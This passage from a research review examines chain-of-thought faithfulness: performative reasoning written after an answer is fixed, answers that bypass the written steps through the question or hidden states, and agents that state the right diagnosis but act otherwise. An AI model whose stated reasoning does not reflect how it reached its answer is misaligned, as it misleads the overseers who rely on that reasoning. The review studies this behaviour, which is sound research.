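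How strongly a mismatch suggests unfaithfulness therefore depends on how often faithful chains end the same way. Suppose that 20% of a model's chains are unfaithful, and that half of those end in an answer that conflicts with the steps. If only 2% of faithful chains end in such an answer, through slips or chance, a mismatch raises the probability of unfaithfulness from 20% to 86%. If the steps leave B a one-in-three chance, as the striped chest does, a third of faithful chains end in B, and the probability rises only to 27%. A mismatch proves unfaithfulness only when the steps rule out B and neither a slip nor a chance choice can explain the mismatch.

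Agreement between the steps and the answer is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. With the same figures and a 2% rate of slips, it lowers the probability of unfaithfulness from 20% to 11%. An unfaithful chain can easily agree with its answer, especially if the model generated the steps to fit. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined about 168,000 steps at which the text did not match an internal signal of the model's answer. In the most common pattern, 58% of these steps, the model's answer was already fixed but it continued to generate plausible reasoning.

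### A bypass that is always open

The structural reason for these difficulties is that a language model computes its answer from the question as well as the steps. *CASE* (2026) writes the process as

p(steps | question) × p(answer | question, steps).

A strict CBM corresponds to a model that computes p(answer | steps) instead. An ordinary language model is closer to the hybrid concept models described earlier, except that its extra input is the entire question, including any hint or misleading detail.

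Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the bypass in the same terms that researchers use for missing concepts. They call a chain of thought complete if

I(question; answer | steps) ≈ 0,

meaning that someone who has read the steps would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the question. Suppose that half the prompts for the triangle problem contain the false hint. The model always writes that the sides are 5, 12 and 13, but it answers 32 with the hint and 30 without it. The steps leave one bit of uncertainty about the answer and the prompt removes all of it, so the bypass carries one bit.

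Completeness for concepts has the form I(Y;X|C), where Y is the right decision. The version for language models instead uses the model's own answer, whether or not it is right. A chain of reasoning can therefore be complete even if it leads the model to a wrong answer, and can be incomplete even if its steps would lead any careful reader to the right one.

Jia and colleagues add two more requirements. The steps must contain enough information to predict the answer, and changing the steps must change the answer. A model can write steps that predict its answer even when the answer was fixed beforehand, so being able to predict the answer from the steps doesn't show that the model used them.

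Measuring these properties is difficult. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where adding a hint changed the answer. One model attributed its answer to the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. Measures of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the model's internal representation of the prompt and the steps ranked the two models correctly, but a measure based on hiding the steps reversed the order.

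A developer can try to close the bypass by blocking the model's access to the question while it writes the answer. But the model still has an internal vector for each word of the steps, and it computed those vectors with access to the question. *CASE* blocks the direct route and counts any information left in the vectors as part of the chain of thought, but that information still bypasses the written steps, so someone who reads only the words can't see it.

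These vectors can hold information that the written steps leave out. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copied single vectors from a run with written steps into a run in which the model answered the same mathematics question directly. This sometimes led to the right answer even when the written steps had been wrong. Concept embedding models have the same weakness.

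Other findings about concept models carry over only in part.

| Finding about concept models | Chain of thought |
|---|---|
| A head can apply a wrong rule to true concepts | Carries over: a model can make a wrong final inference from true steps |
| Missing concepts limit the accuracy of a strict model | Does not carry over: a language model can take the missing information from the question |
| Comparing a score with the true concept value reveals leakage | Hard to apply: a chain has no fixed list of concepts with a true value for each |
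| Trying to rebuild the decisions from the displayed scores can reveal a bypass | Carries over in part: the steps often state the answer, which makes it easy to predict however the model reached it |
| If the concepts are complete and the head's rule is right, correcting every concept in a strict model gives the right decision | Does not carry over: the model can still answer from the question |

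The size of an effect in one kind of model doesn't predict its size in another either. The difference between a concept embedding model's decisions about bird photographs and the decisions rebuilt from its concept scores can't be used to estimate how often a language model ignores its reasoning steps.

A model also cannot always reach the answer by bypassing its chain of thought. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a standard language model can compute without the content of that chain. On two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH-500, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. These models evidently need the chain for many hard problems, but the proof holds even if the chain's text is unfaithful or unreadable.

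## Correct written steps followed by wrong answers

Some experiments score a language model's steps and its answer separately and count how often only one of them is right. Others edit the steps and check whether the answer changes, which gives better evidence of whether the model used them. Both kinds of experiment have found correct steps followed by wrong answers, but how often this happens depends heavily on the model, the task and the scoring.

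### Steps that a program can check

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, to write steps that a program could check. Each question came with the text needed to answer it. One question was who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The first step names the type of question, here "during". The second selects the relevant fact from that text: he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, so the answer is the museum.

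They tested Llama and Qwen on three sets of questions: CoTemp, which asks about overlapping periods like these; MARCO, which contains real Bing search queries; and bAbI, which tests simple reading comprehension. They report that Llama gave a wrong answer after correct steps in up to 51.8% of CoTemp samples, 94.8% of MARCO samples and 5.5% of bAbI samples. Qwen's figures were 42.8%, 93.1% and 4.5%.

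The paper doesn't state the denominator for these percentages, but its other figures imply that they are shares of the chains with correct steps. They can't all be shares of the test questions, because at most 66.3% of Llama's MARCO answers were wrong. Of Llama's 337 right answers to 1,000 MARCO questions, 327 followed wrong steps, which leaves 10 that followed correct ones. If another 181 chains with correct steps led to wrong answers, the share is 181 out of 191, or 94.8%. The same calculation works for both models on MARCO and bAbI.

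| Model and questions | Right answers after correct steps | Right answers after wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MARCO | 10 of 191 (5%) | 327 of 809 (40%) |
| Qwen, MARCO | 25 of 363 (7%) | 238 of 637 (37%) |
| Llama, bAbI | 86 of 91 (95%) | 269 of 285 (94%) |
| Qwen, bAbI | 85 of 89 (96%) | 270 of 287 (94%) |

On bAbI, the models answered about equally well whether their steps were right or wrong. On MARCO, they did far worse after correct steps than after wrong ones, but the scoring is a more likely cause than the models' reasoning. A MARCO answer can be a free-form description, and Bhambri and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether such an answer matched the reference. If they required nearly the same wording, they would have marked many good answers wrong, perhaps mostly on questions where the relevant passage is easy to find but the answer can be phrased in many ways.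 Qwen scored 0% on both MARCO and bAbI before training, which also suggests that the scoring was strict about form.

The MARCO figure is therefore poor evidence that correct steps lead to wrong answers. CoTemp is better evidence because its answers are short names. On CoTemp, Llama answered correctly after 48% of its correct chains and Qwen after 57%. The 28% figure in the abstract is a share of test-set problems, but the project page of Bhambri and colleagues presents it as the share of correct steps that led to right answers. That reading doesn't fit the CoTemp results.

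### Training on wrong steps

Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on steps that named the wrong type of question and the wrong fact but always ended in the right answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers after each kind of training.

| Model and questions | Trained without steps | Trained on correct steps | Trained on wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
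| Qwen 1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama 1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
| Qwen 1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Training on wrong steps led to better answers than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the steps and ignored their meaning. The training encourages this, because when every example pairs false steps with a true answer, a model can fit the examples only by taking the answer from the question and its text. The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer without using its steps, but not that a model trained on correct steps does so.

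For the models trained on wrong steps, a statistical test showed no significant link between correct steps and right answers. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the two are independent, but failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists.

Results from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters can show that correct steps may not lead to right answers, but not how often this happens in larger models. On CoTemp, the two small models scored 6 and 11 percentage points higher with wrong steps than with correct ones, but the experiment's only larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored almost 3 points lower. The steps consisted only of a category label and a copied fact, whereas a leading model's chain of thought may contain calculations that the model can't do without writing them down. Bhambri and colleagues limit their findings to the kinds of question and sizes of model they tested.

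Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewarded small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) for right answers. Some quickly earned almost the maximum reward by memorising training examples, but their steps didn't justify their answers and they improved little on new problems. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on explicit reasoning before rewarding its answers made its steps support those answers better and helped it with new problems, whereas training it on final solutions alone did not.

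### The steps that people prefer

Bhambri and colleagues then asked 100 people to rate four kinds of reasoning text for CoTemp questions. Each group of 25 saw one kind: the long chains of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards, or the short checkable steps. People rated how well the text helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, giving the R1 chains 3.31 and the checkable steps 4.86 on a five-point scale. They also found the R1 chains much more demanding to read.

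Training on the R1 chains still produced the most accurate answers in three of four models, while training on the checkable steps produced the least accurate. A related study with 125 people, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), also found that R1 chains were the hardest to interpret but gave the best results in three of four models.

The ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Even the questions labelled "faithfulness" asked only whether the text had gaps and agreed with the supplied facts.

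### Editing the steps

A researcher can test whether a model uses its steps by changing them while keeping the question the same. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several such tests, and most later ones build on them. The table shows four kinds of edit for the triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm.

| Edit | Example | Why the answer may stay at 30 even if the model normally uses its steps |
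|---|---|---|
| Delete a step | Remove "the third side is 13" | The model works out the 13 again from the question |
| Alter a step | Change the 13 to 14 | The model notices the mistake and corrects it |
| Transplant steps | Insert the steps for another triangle | The model sees that they don't fit the question |
| Cut the steps short | Stop after "the third side is 13" and demand an answer | The model does the last sum without writing it down |

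A changed answer is usually more informative, especially if it follows from the edited steps. If the model answers 31 after someone changes 13 to 14, it has almost certainly used the altered number. If it answers 7 instead, the edit may just have disrupted its calculation.

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without writing steps, the model could correctly answer most of the science questions, including 96% of the easiest set, but only 28% of the algebra problems. Replacing the steps with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain the benefit of writing steps.

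Answers can depend on the written steps even when those steps barely improve accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on the steps more than they did on any other set except algebra.

The way a model produces its steps also affects how much its answer depends on them. According to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed the answer most often when the model had split the question into parts and answered each part separately.

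### Driving plans that ignore the reasoning

Some driving systems first describe the scene and explain what the car should do, then output a path. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset called DriveMind to test whether the explanation affects the path. It has about 50,000 examples from real drives. Each includes camera images and a text description of the car's current motion, its recent positions and its navigation goal. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model without some of these inputs or without the reasoning. They scored each version on how well its planned path matched a human driver's over three seconds.

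| Inputs | Written reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Images and all text | Yes | 92.56 |
| Images and all text | No | 92.58 |
| All text, no images | No | 92.92 |
| Images, current motion and navigation goal | Yes | 82.82 |
| Images and navigation goal | Yes | 57.70 |
| Images only | Yes | 54.56 |

Leaving out the reasoning made almost no difference to the score, but leaving out all the text inputs lowered it by 38 points. Most of that drop came from removing the car's current motion and recent positions. Removing the navigation goal as well lowered the score by only about 3 more points. When the car followed its plans in a simulation, leaving out all the text inputs lowered the score by less, from 92.38 to 79.19, and leaving out the reasoning still made no difference.

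Training a model without reasoning can show that the task doesn't require it, but not that a model with reasoning ignores its own. Song and colleagues therefore also replaced the driving decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left appeared in the text as a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model's reasoning still supported the correct direction, such as a left turn, but its planned path followed the false movement data and went the other way.

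This is strong evidence that these models don't plan from their reasoning, but the task hardly required them to. Over three seconds, a car mostly continues as it was going, so a model without camera images could score as well as one with them. Also, a language model that had seen the human driver's path wrote the training explanations. The results are therefore weak evidence about driving tasks in which current motion is a poor guide to the right path.

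Song and colleagues ran a similar test on the much larger GPT-4o, without training it for driving. They added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed. The model described the car as moving straight ahead, but its planned end point moved by 2.55 metres on average, about a third more than the false speed alone would explain.

### Medical answers that follow the reasoning

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) found much stronger dependence in two models that answer questions about medical images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Another language model changed one clinical detail in each model's reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a mass was present, and identified the answer that the edited text implied. The main results cover closed questions, mostly yes-or-no ones, where the edit should have changed the answer.

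A model might follow edited text only because it defers to whatever a user supplies. To distinguish this from the model using its own reasoning, the researchers presented the same edited text in different ways. In one condition, they put it where the model's reasoning would normally appear and let the model continue. In the others, they supplied it in the prompt as evidence, with or without an instruction to trust it, or attributed it to a particular source. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the edited text implied.

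| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As its own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As evidence, with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As evidence, without that instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As "a senior radiologist's note" | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As "a medical student's note" | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

The instruction to trust the text made little difference to LLaVA-Med but accounted for about a sixth of the changes in MedGemma's answers. MedGemma also followed a senior radiologist slightly more often than it followed a student. Rewording the reasoning without changing clinical facts altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the edited clinical details caused most of the changes.

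The position of the edited text affected LLaVA-Med more than any label did. The model followed the text more than four times as often when it replaced the model's own reasoning as when a prompt described it as the model's own. A researcher who tested LLaVA-Med only with evidence in the prompt would conclude that the model mostly ignores its reasoning.

The controls don't rule out every kind of deference, because a model may also follow any text put in place of its reasoning. The test shows that edited reasoning can change an answer, but not that the original reasoning produced the original answer. The model may have recognised a mass in the image, written that there was one, and followed the text only after an edit made it disagree with the image.

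Many edits also came close to changing the answer. If the question is whether there is a mass, changing "there is a mass" to "there is no mass" leaves the model with little to infer. When the edit changed whether something was present, LLaVA-Med followed it 86.0% of the time and MedGemma 74.3%. When the edit swapped left and right, they followed it 17.2% and 47.4% of the time, though on only 29 and 38 questions. A model may therefore write the correct side and still answer with the wrong one.

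### Answers that settle before the reasoning ends

A model may use its early steps and ignore its later ones. Scalena and colleagues looked for the point where a model stops using its steps. They cut off the reasoning of three open-weight models after each sentence and prompted for an answer, using mathematics, logic and science problems. In most chains of reasoning, the probability of the model's final answer rose sharply at a single sentence and then stayed high. In one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

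The position of that sentence depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often settled on its answer after 13–23% of the reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The remaining text often included doubts or repeated checks, but the answer rarely changed.

To test this further, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems, raising or lowering each by at most 5.

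| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, edits before it settled | Answer unchanged, edits after it settled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early steps clearly matter. But changing half of the numbers in the later steps also altered 28% of answers, although Scalena and colleagues describe those steps as having little or no influence. Their comparison also makes the later steps look less important, because the model could still read the intact early steps when the later ones were edited. When they edited the early steps, they removed the later ones, which left the model with no correct copy of the calculation.

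They kept only chains in which the model needed the reasoning, meaning that it answered wrongly without the reasoning and became much more confident with it. Their result is therefore evidence both for and against the model's dependence on its reasoning. They also warn that demanding an answer may push a model to commit to one earlier than it otherwise would.

Later work found that models also settle early on wrong answers. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that a reasoning model settled on its answer before the end in 88% of reasoning chains on one set of problems and 83% on another. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, 59% of the reasoning came after the model had settled, compared with about two thirds in chains that ended in a right one. A model that has already settled on an answer can write several correct checks after a mistake without correcting the mistake.

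A model that settles on an answer early may still have chosen it during the reasoning. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined questions about images that a model had answered wrongly. Before any reasoning, the model slightly favoured the correct option on average. After the first quarter of the reasoning, it favoured the wrong one and didn't change back. The early steps may have caused some of these errors. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that, in puzzles with many valid solutions, commitment to one solution grew over much of the reasoning and jumped when the model first tried out a value.

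In other cases, the model settles on an answer first, and the written reasoning only justifies it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where the model lists the relevant factors, weighs them sensibly and sometimes mentions the decisive one, but then gives an answer that doesn't take them into account. The paper's evidence from the model's internal activity is preliminary.

### How scoring can create the effect

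In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "step necessity". One task was to sort news stories into categories such as "world" and "business", and a program had to find the chosen category in each response.

The program's first version searched for the category names in a fixed order, starting with "world". If the reasoning about a business story mentioned world markets, the program could record "world" even though the model's answer was "business". Deleting the sentence with that word would then change the recorded answer but not the model's. This error accounted for most of the wrong answers and nearly all of the apparent dependence on the steps: after the researchers changed the program to check the end of the response first, Claude Opus's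 accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and its step necessity fell from 73% to 3.5%.

Some of Basu and Chakraborty's remaining results look similar. On the same news stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 36% accuracy and 76% step necessity. On medical questions that Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered with about 90% accuracy, Gemini has 42% accuracy and 65% step necessity. Basu and Chakraborty attribute Gemini's low accuracy to genuinely wrong conclusions, but the faulty program produced the same combination of low accuracy and high necessity for Claude.

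The same doubt applies to Basu and Chakraborty's main counter-evidence. They conclude that OpenAI's o4-mini truly depends on its steps, because deleting one changed its answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. One of those tasks was deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. When they showed the model the review with only one of the model's steps, it gave its original answer just 1.6% of the time, although guessing would match it about half the time. Most of these responses probably contained no readable answer, which the scoring would count as a changed answer. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, scored 0% on the same task when asked to answer without steps. A score so far below chance suggests that answers were missing, not that the model can't do the task without reasoning, as Basu and Chakraborty conclude.

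A more convincing result comes from reviews that the researchers wrote for the test. When a review contained a single clue, deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When the clues conflicted, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, deleting a step changed the answer 35% of the time. The rate also rose for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 8% to 28%, and for GPT-OSS-120B, from 18% to 30%. The models and the scoring stayed the same, so the difference probably comes from the reviews, though answers to mixed reviews may be less stable regardless of what the steps contain.

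Low step necessity also doesn't prove that a model ignored its written steps. The deletion test shows the model the question again, so a capable model can solve it from scratch. Step necessity can also be zero when the model relies on steps that repeat each other. If two sentences both note that a film is slow, deleting either one leaves the other. Two sentences that are each sufficient for the answer are enough to produce GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, although Basu and Chakraborty argue that this figure would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning.

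When a test cuts a model's reasoning short and asks for an answer, the model may continue calculating in its response, and a scorer could wrongly record that it already had the answer. To avoid this error, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes such responses. It also distinguishes the point at which a model can first give the right answer from the point after which it keeps giving it, since a model that has the right answer halfway through can still lose it by the end.

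## Right diagnosis, wrong action

Some language models work as agents, making a series of decisions such as how much stock a shop should order each week. They often write down what they think is happening before they act. The knowing-doing gap is the difference between how often an agent states the right diagnosis and how often it acts as that diagnosis requires. An agent that diagnoses the problem correctly in 90% of weeks but responds correctly in only 60% has a gap of 30 percentage points.

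The size of the gap doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose an agent writes that the port is congested and deliveries will be late, then orders nothing, and the shop runs out of stock. At least four explanations are possible.

| Cause | What happened in the shop |
|---|---|
| A poor policy over correct beliefs | The agent expects late deliveries, and its rule is to stop ordering until the port clears |
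| A belief that is present but unused | The model holds the information that the port is congested, but computes its order from last week's sales alone |
| A misjudged cost | The agent expects to run out, but treats a lost sale as cheaper than storing spare stock |
| A rationale that never governed the action | The order would have been the same whatever the agent had written about the port |

When a wrong action results from a poor policy or a misjudged cost, the written reasons can still be faithful, because they may report what produced the action. They are unfaithful if they never influenced it. In the DriveMind models, for example, the reasoning hardly affected the planned paths.

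### Buttons that the model never presses

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, provides an early measurement of the gap. It used a bandit task, named after the slot machine. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible from several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. A greedy player keeps pressing the best button found so far, and may never discover a better one.

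A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) avoids this by giving less-tried buttons a bonus. In the version that the model wrote out, each button's value is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current step and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. An untried button has n = 0 and therefore an infinite value, so a player who follows the rule tries every button before pressing any of them again.

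Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to write out the method, compute the values and act on them. It played 64 games, with 3,200 button presses in total. The researchers counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. The table shows the share of all presses in each category.

| | Button with the highest value | Greedy choice | Other |
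|---|---|---|---|
| Right rationale | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Wrong rationale | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The paper reports that 87% of the rationales were correct, though the first row adds up to about 90%. After a correct rationale, 64% of presses were greedy and only 24% were optimal.

The greedy presses in these figures are all failures to try a new button, which is a narrower problem than the figures suggest. Schmied and colleagues call a press greedy if the button has the highest value among those already tried, but count it as optimal if it also has the highest value overall. Since an untried button has infinite value, a press can count as greedy only while at least one button remains untried. A model that never presses one of the buttons can therefore make almost 50 of these errors in a single game.

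In the paper's printed example, the model had pressed only blue and green. It gave them values of 1.17 and 1.47 and correctly noted that the other buttons had infinite values, adding "We'll explore these later". It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. The computed values were good enough for the rationale to count as right, but the model drew a false conclusion from them and acted on it. This looks more like a poor policy than a rationale that had no effect on the action.

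When the researchers made the models try every button at the start of a game, the 27B model came close to UCB's performance, so it could evidently use information about rewards but did too little to gather it. Greedy play doesn't always lose much reward in such short games, though. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than UCB, which has to use 20 presses to try each button once.

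Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning, which made the written reasoning and button presses that earned more reward more likely. After 30,000 updates, both models lost less reward than before. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding one point of reward during training for pressing an untried button raised the share from 50% to 70%.

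According to the abstract, training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the gap in the 27B model and trained the smaller ones. More exploration should reduce the kind of error they counted. *When Greedy Wins*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, notes that such training improves results on bandit tasks, but that it has been unclear how the training shapes exploration and how well it generalises.

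### Twenty-six weeks of orders

In a bandit game, a researcher can calculate the right action at every step. Longer tasks often have hidden causes, so a high final cost could mean the agent misread the situation or responded badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) uses a simulation to separate these two errors.

The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Demand is about 20 units a week. The basic sea route costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 per unit, arrives the next week, and is limited to 20 units a week. Storing or transporting a unit costs $1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

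Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each moves randomly between normal and stressed conditions. The agent sees only weekly symptoms, some of them misleading. For example, canal traffic drops the same way in the first week of a closure as in a false alarm.

The agent must write a rationale with every order. Another language model reads only the rationale and lists the factors that the agent describes as current problems. This lets Deb and Krishnan score the stated diagnosis separately from the cost.

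They compare the cost with those of two computer programs that face exactly the same events. The simpler one, called the floor, ignores all the symptoms and orders enough each week to bring the total on hand and in transit up to about 93 units. The reference policy sees the same weekly report as the agent. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. The agent's skill score is

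(floor's cost − agent's cost) / (floor's cost − reference policy's cost).

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the floor, and a score of 1 means it matched the reference policy. In one run, the floor cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Sonnet 5 scored 562/2,169, or 0.26.

In July 2026, Deb and Krishnan ran four models on the same 50 simulated histories. In 15 of these, the "persistent" histories, port congestion lasted several weeks and overlapped with a rise in demand. The last column gives the share of correctly diagnosed stress weeks that still ended with too little stock in the persistent histories.

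| Model | Stress episodes named | Mean skill | Median skill | Runs cheaper than the floor | Shortages despite diagnosis, persistent histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 43% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 40% |

The models named almost the same share of the problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed widely. Grok and DeepSeek named problems slightly sooner than the two more successful models, so the ability to name a problem can't explain most of the difference in cost.

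DeepSeek beat the floor in more than half of its runs, so its negative mean partly reflects a few very bad scores. The score also exaggerates losses when the reference policy saved little. Overspending by $500 lowers the score by 1 if the reference policy saved $500, but by 0.1 if the policy saved $5,000.

### How much of the shortage was avoidable

Severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to handle, so the shortage rates of 34–43% may not show that the models failed to act on what they knew. To check for this, Deb and Krishnan compared the stress weeks that the models diagnosed with those they missed, across all 50 histories.

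| Model | Shortages in diagnosed stress weeks | Shortages in undiagnosed stress weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 24% | 12% |

Every model had shortages more often when it had diagnosed the problem. Diagnosis is unlikely to cause shortages, so the models probably diagnosed the problem in the worst weeks and missed it in the mild ones.

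The measure counts a shortage in the same week as the diagnosis, but even air freight takes a week to arrive, so an order placed with the diagnosis can't prevent that shortage. In a long episode, orders from earlier weeks could have helped, which makes the persistent histories the most informative. But Deb and Krishnan report this rate only for the four models. Without the reference policy's rate in the same weeks, it isn't clear how many of the shortages were avoidable.

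A low shortage rate isn't necessarily good. Grok had the lowest rate but a negative skill score. An agent can avoid shortages by spending more on protection than the shortages would have cost.

### What the reference policy knows

The skill score avoids these problems because it counts all costs and compares them with those of a reference policy that uses the same weekly reports. However, the reference policy has an advantage over the language models because it also uses the simulation's exact probabilities, such as the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, up to a limit of eight weeks, while the models get only a description in words.

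Deb and Krishnan disclose this but still attribute the shortfall from 1 to how the model acts on its beliefs rather than how it forms them. That goes too far because a model can correctly name congestion and still be wrong about how long it will last, and the best order depends on the duration. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from missing knowledge.

The advantage can't explain the differences between the models, which all received the same description. It also can't explain why Grok and DeepSeek scored below zero on average, since the floor doesn't use the symptoms. The reference policy is also imperfect, because it considers only a few possible actions each week and never pays for a report on the true state of the canal or the supplier, which the models can do. In 33 of 196 scored runs, a model did better than the reference policy's average.

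### Doing too little and doing too much

The written rationales suggest what went wrong in the run where Claude scored 0.26. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24. Claude noticed the problem in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, even though many of them were held up by the congestion it had diagnosed. It went four consecutive weeks without stock, which cost $660–823 per week.

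The decisions that emptied the shelves came before week 22, although that week's rationale looks like the main mistake. A sea order placed in week 22 would not have arrived before week 25. The reference policy kept placing modest orders throughout the congestion, and they arrived as it cleared. Claude's rationales are consistent with a poor policy based on a correct belief, since it said it was waiting for the port to clear, and it did wait.

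DeepSeek made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight price for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered another 80 units when 117 were already in transit. Together, those units would cover almost ten weeks of demand. The closure ended in week 5, but the costs continued, and the run scored −1.45.

Claude also overspent on air freight in some runs. In each of the nine runs where it did worse than the floor, it spent more on air freight than its shortfall. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so Claude was responding to real problems but spending too much on them. Flying in a unit costs $15 and a lost sale costs $20, so air freight is worth buying only when a lost sale is likely.

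Deb and Krishnan see the reverse problem in GPT-5.4, which never fixed its freight price in 87% of the histories with a price spike and never inspected a delivery in 63% of those with serious quality problems. But these omissions may often have been right. Fixing the price after a spike has begun locks in the high price. An inspection recovers about 70% of the defective units. At the simulation's highest defect rate of 6%, a delivery of 20 units contains 1.2 defective ones on average, so an inspection recovers 0.84 of a unit. Each recovered unit saves at most $15 in repairs and $20 in lost sales, so the inspection costs $40 and saves at most about $29. An agent that identifies the quality problem is therefore right not to inspect a delivery of this size.

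This experiment is good evidence that naming a problem doesn't ensure a sensible response. It is weaker evidence about why, because the researchers ran each model only once per history and analysed only Claude's and GPT-5.4's responses in detail.

### Beliefs and choices in a maze

Rationales show only the beliefs that a model states. Deb and Krishnan describe two 2026 studies that also examined the models' internal states. In strategic games, models often held accurate internal beliefs about their opponent, but these beliefs were only weakly linked to the models' moves. In decisions about whether to use a tool, the internal signals for "a tool is needed" and for the action itself diverged in the later layers of the network.

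In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far a choice departs from the beliefs behind it. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a text maze in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, moving one cell at a time. They analysed 3,194 moves from 200 runs.

Their method needs two estimates. The first is the model's belief about its situation (its location, whether it has the key and whether the door is open), which they estimated by training probes on the model's internal activations. The second is the value the model seems to place on each situation, which they inferred from the moves it chose.

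Let V(s,a) be the value of the situation that move a leads to from situation s. If E is an average over the situations that the model might believe it is in, and a* is the move it made, then the expected loss compared with knowing the situation and choosing the best move is

Δ = E[max V(s,a)] − E[V(s,a*)],

where the maximum is over the possible moves. This splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

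- R = max E[V(s,a)] − E[V(s,a*)] is the belief-action gap, the loss from not choosing the best move given the belief.
- I = E[max V(s,a)] − max E[V(s,a)] is the loss from not being sure of the situation.

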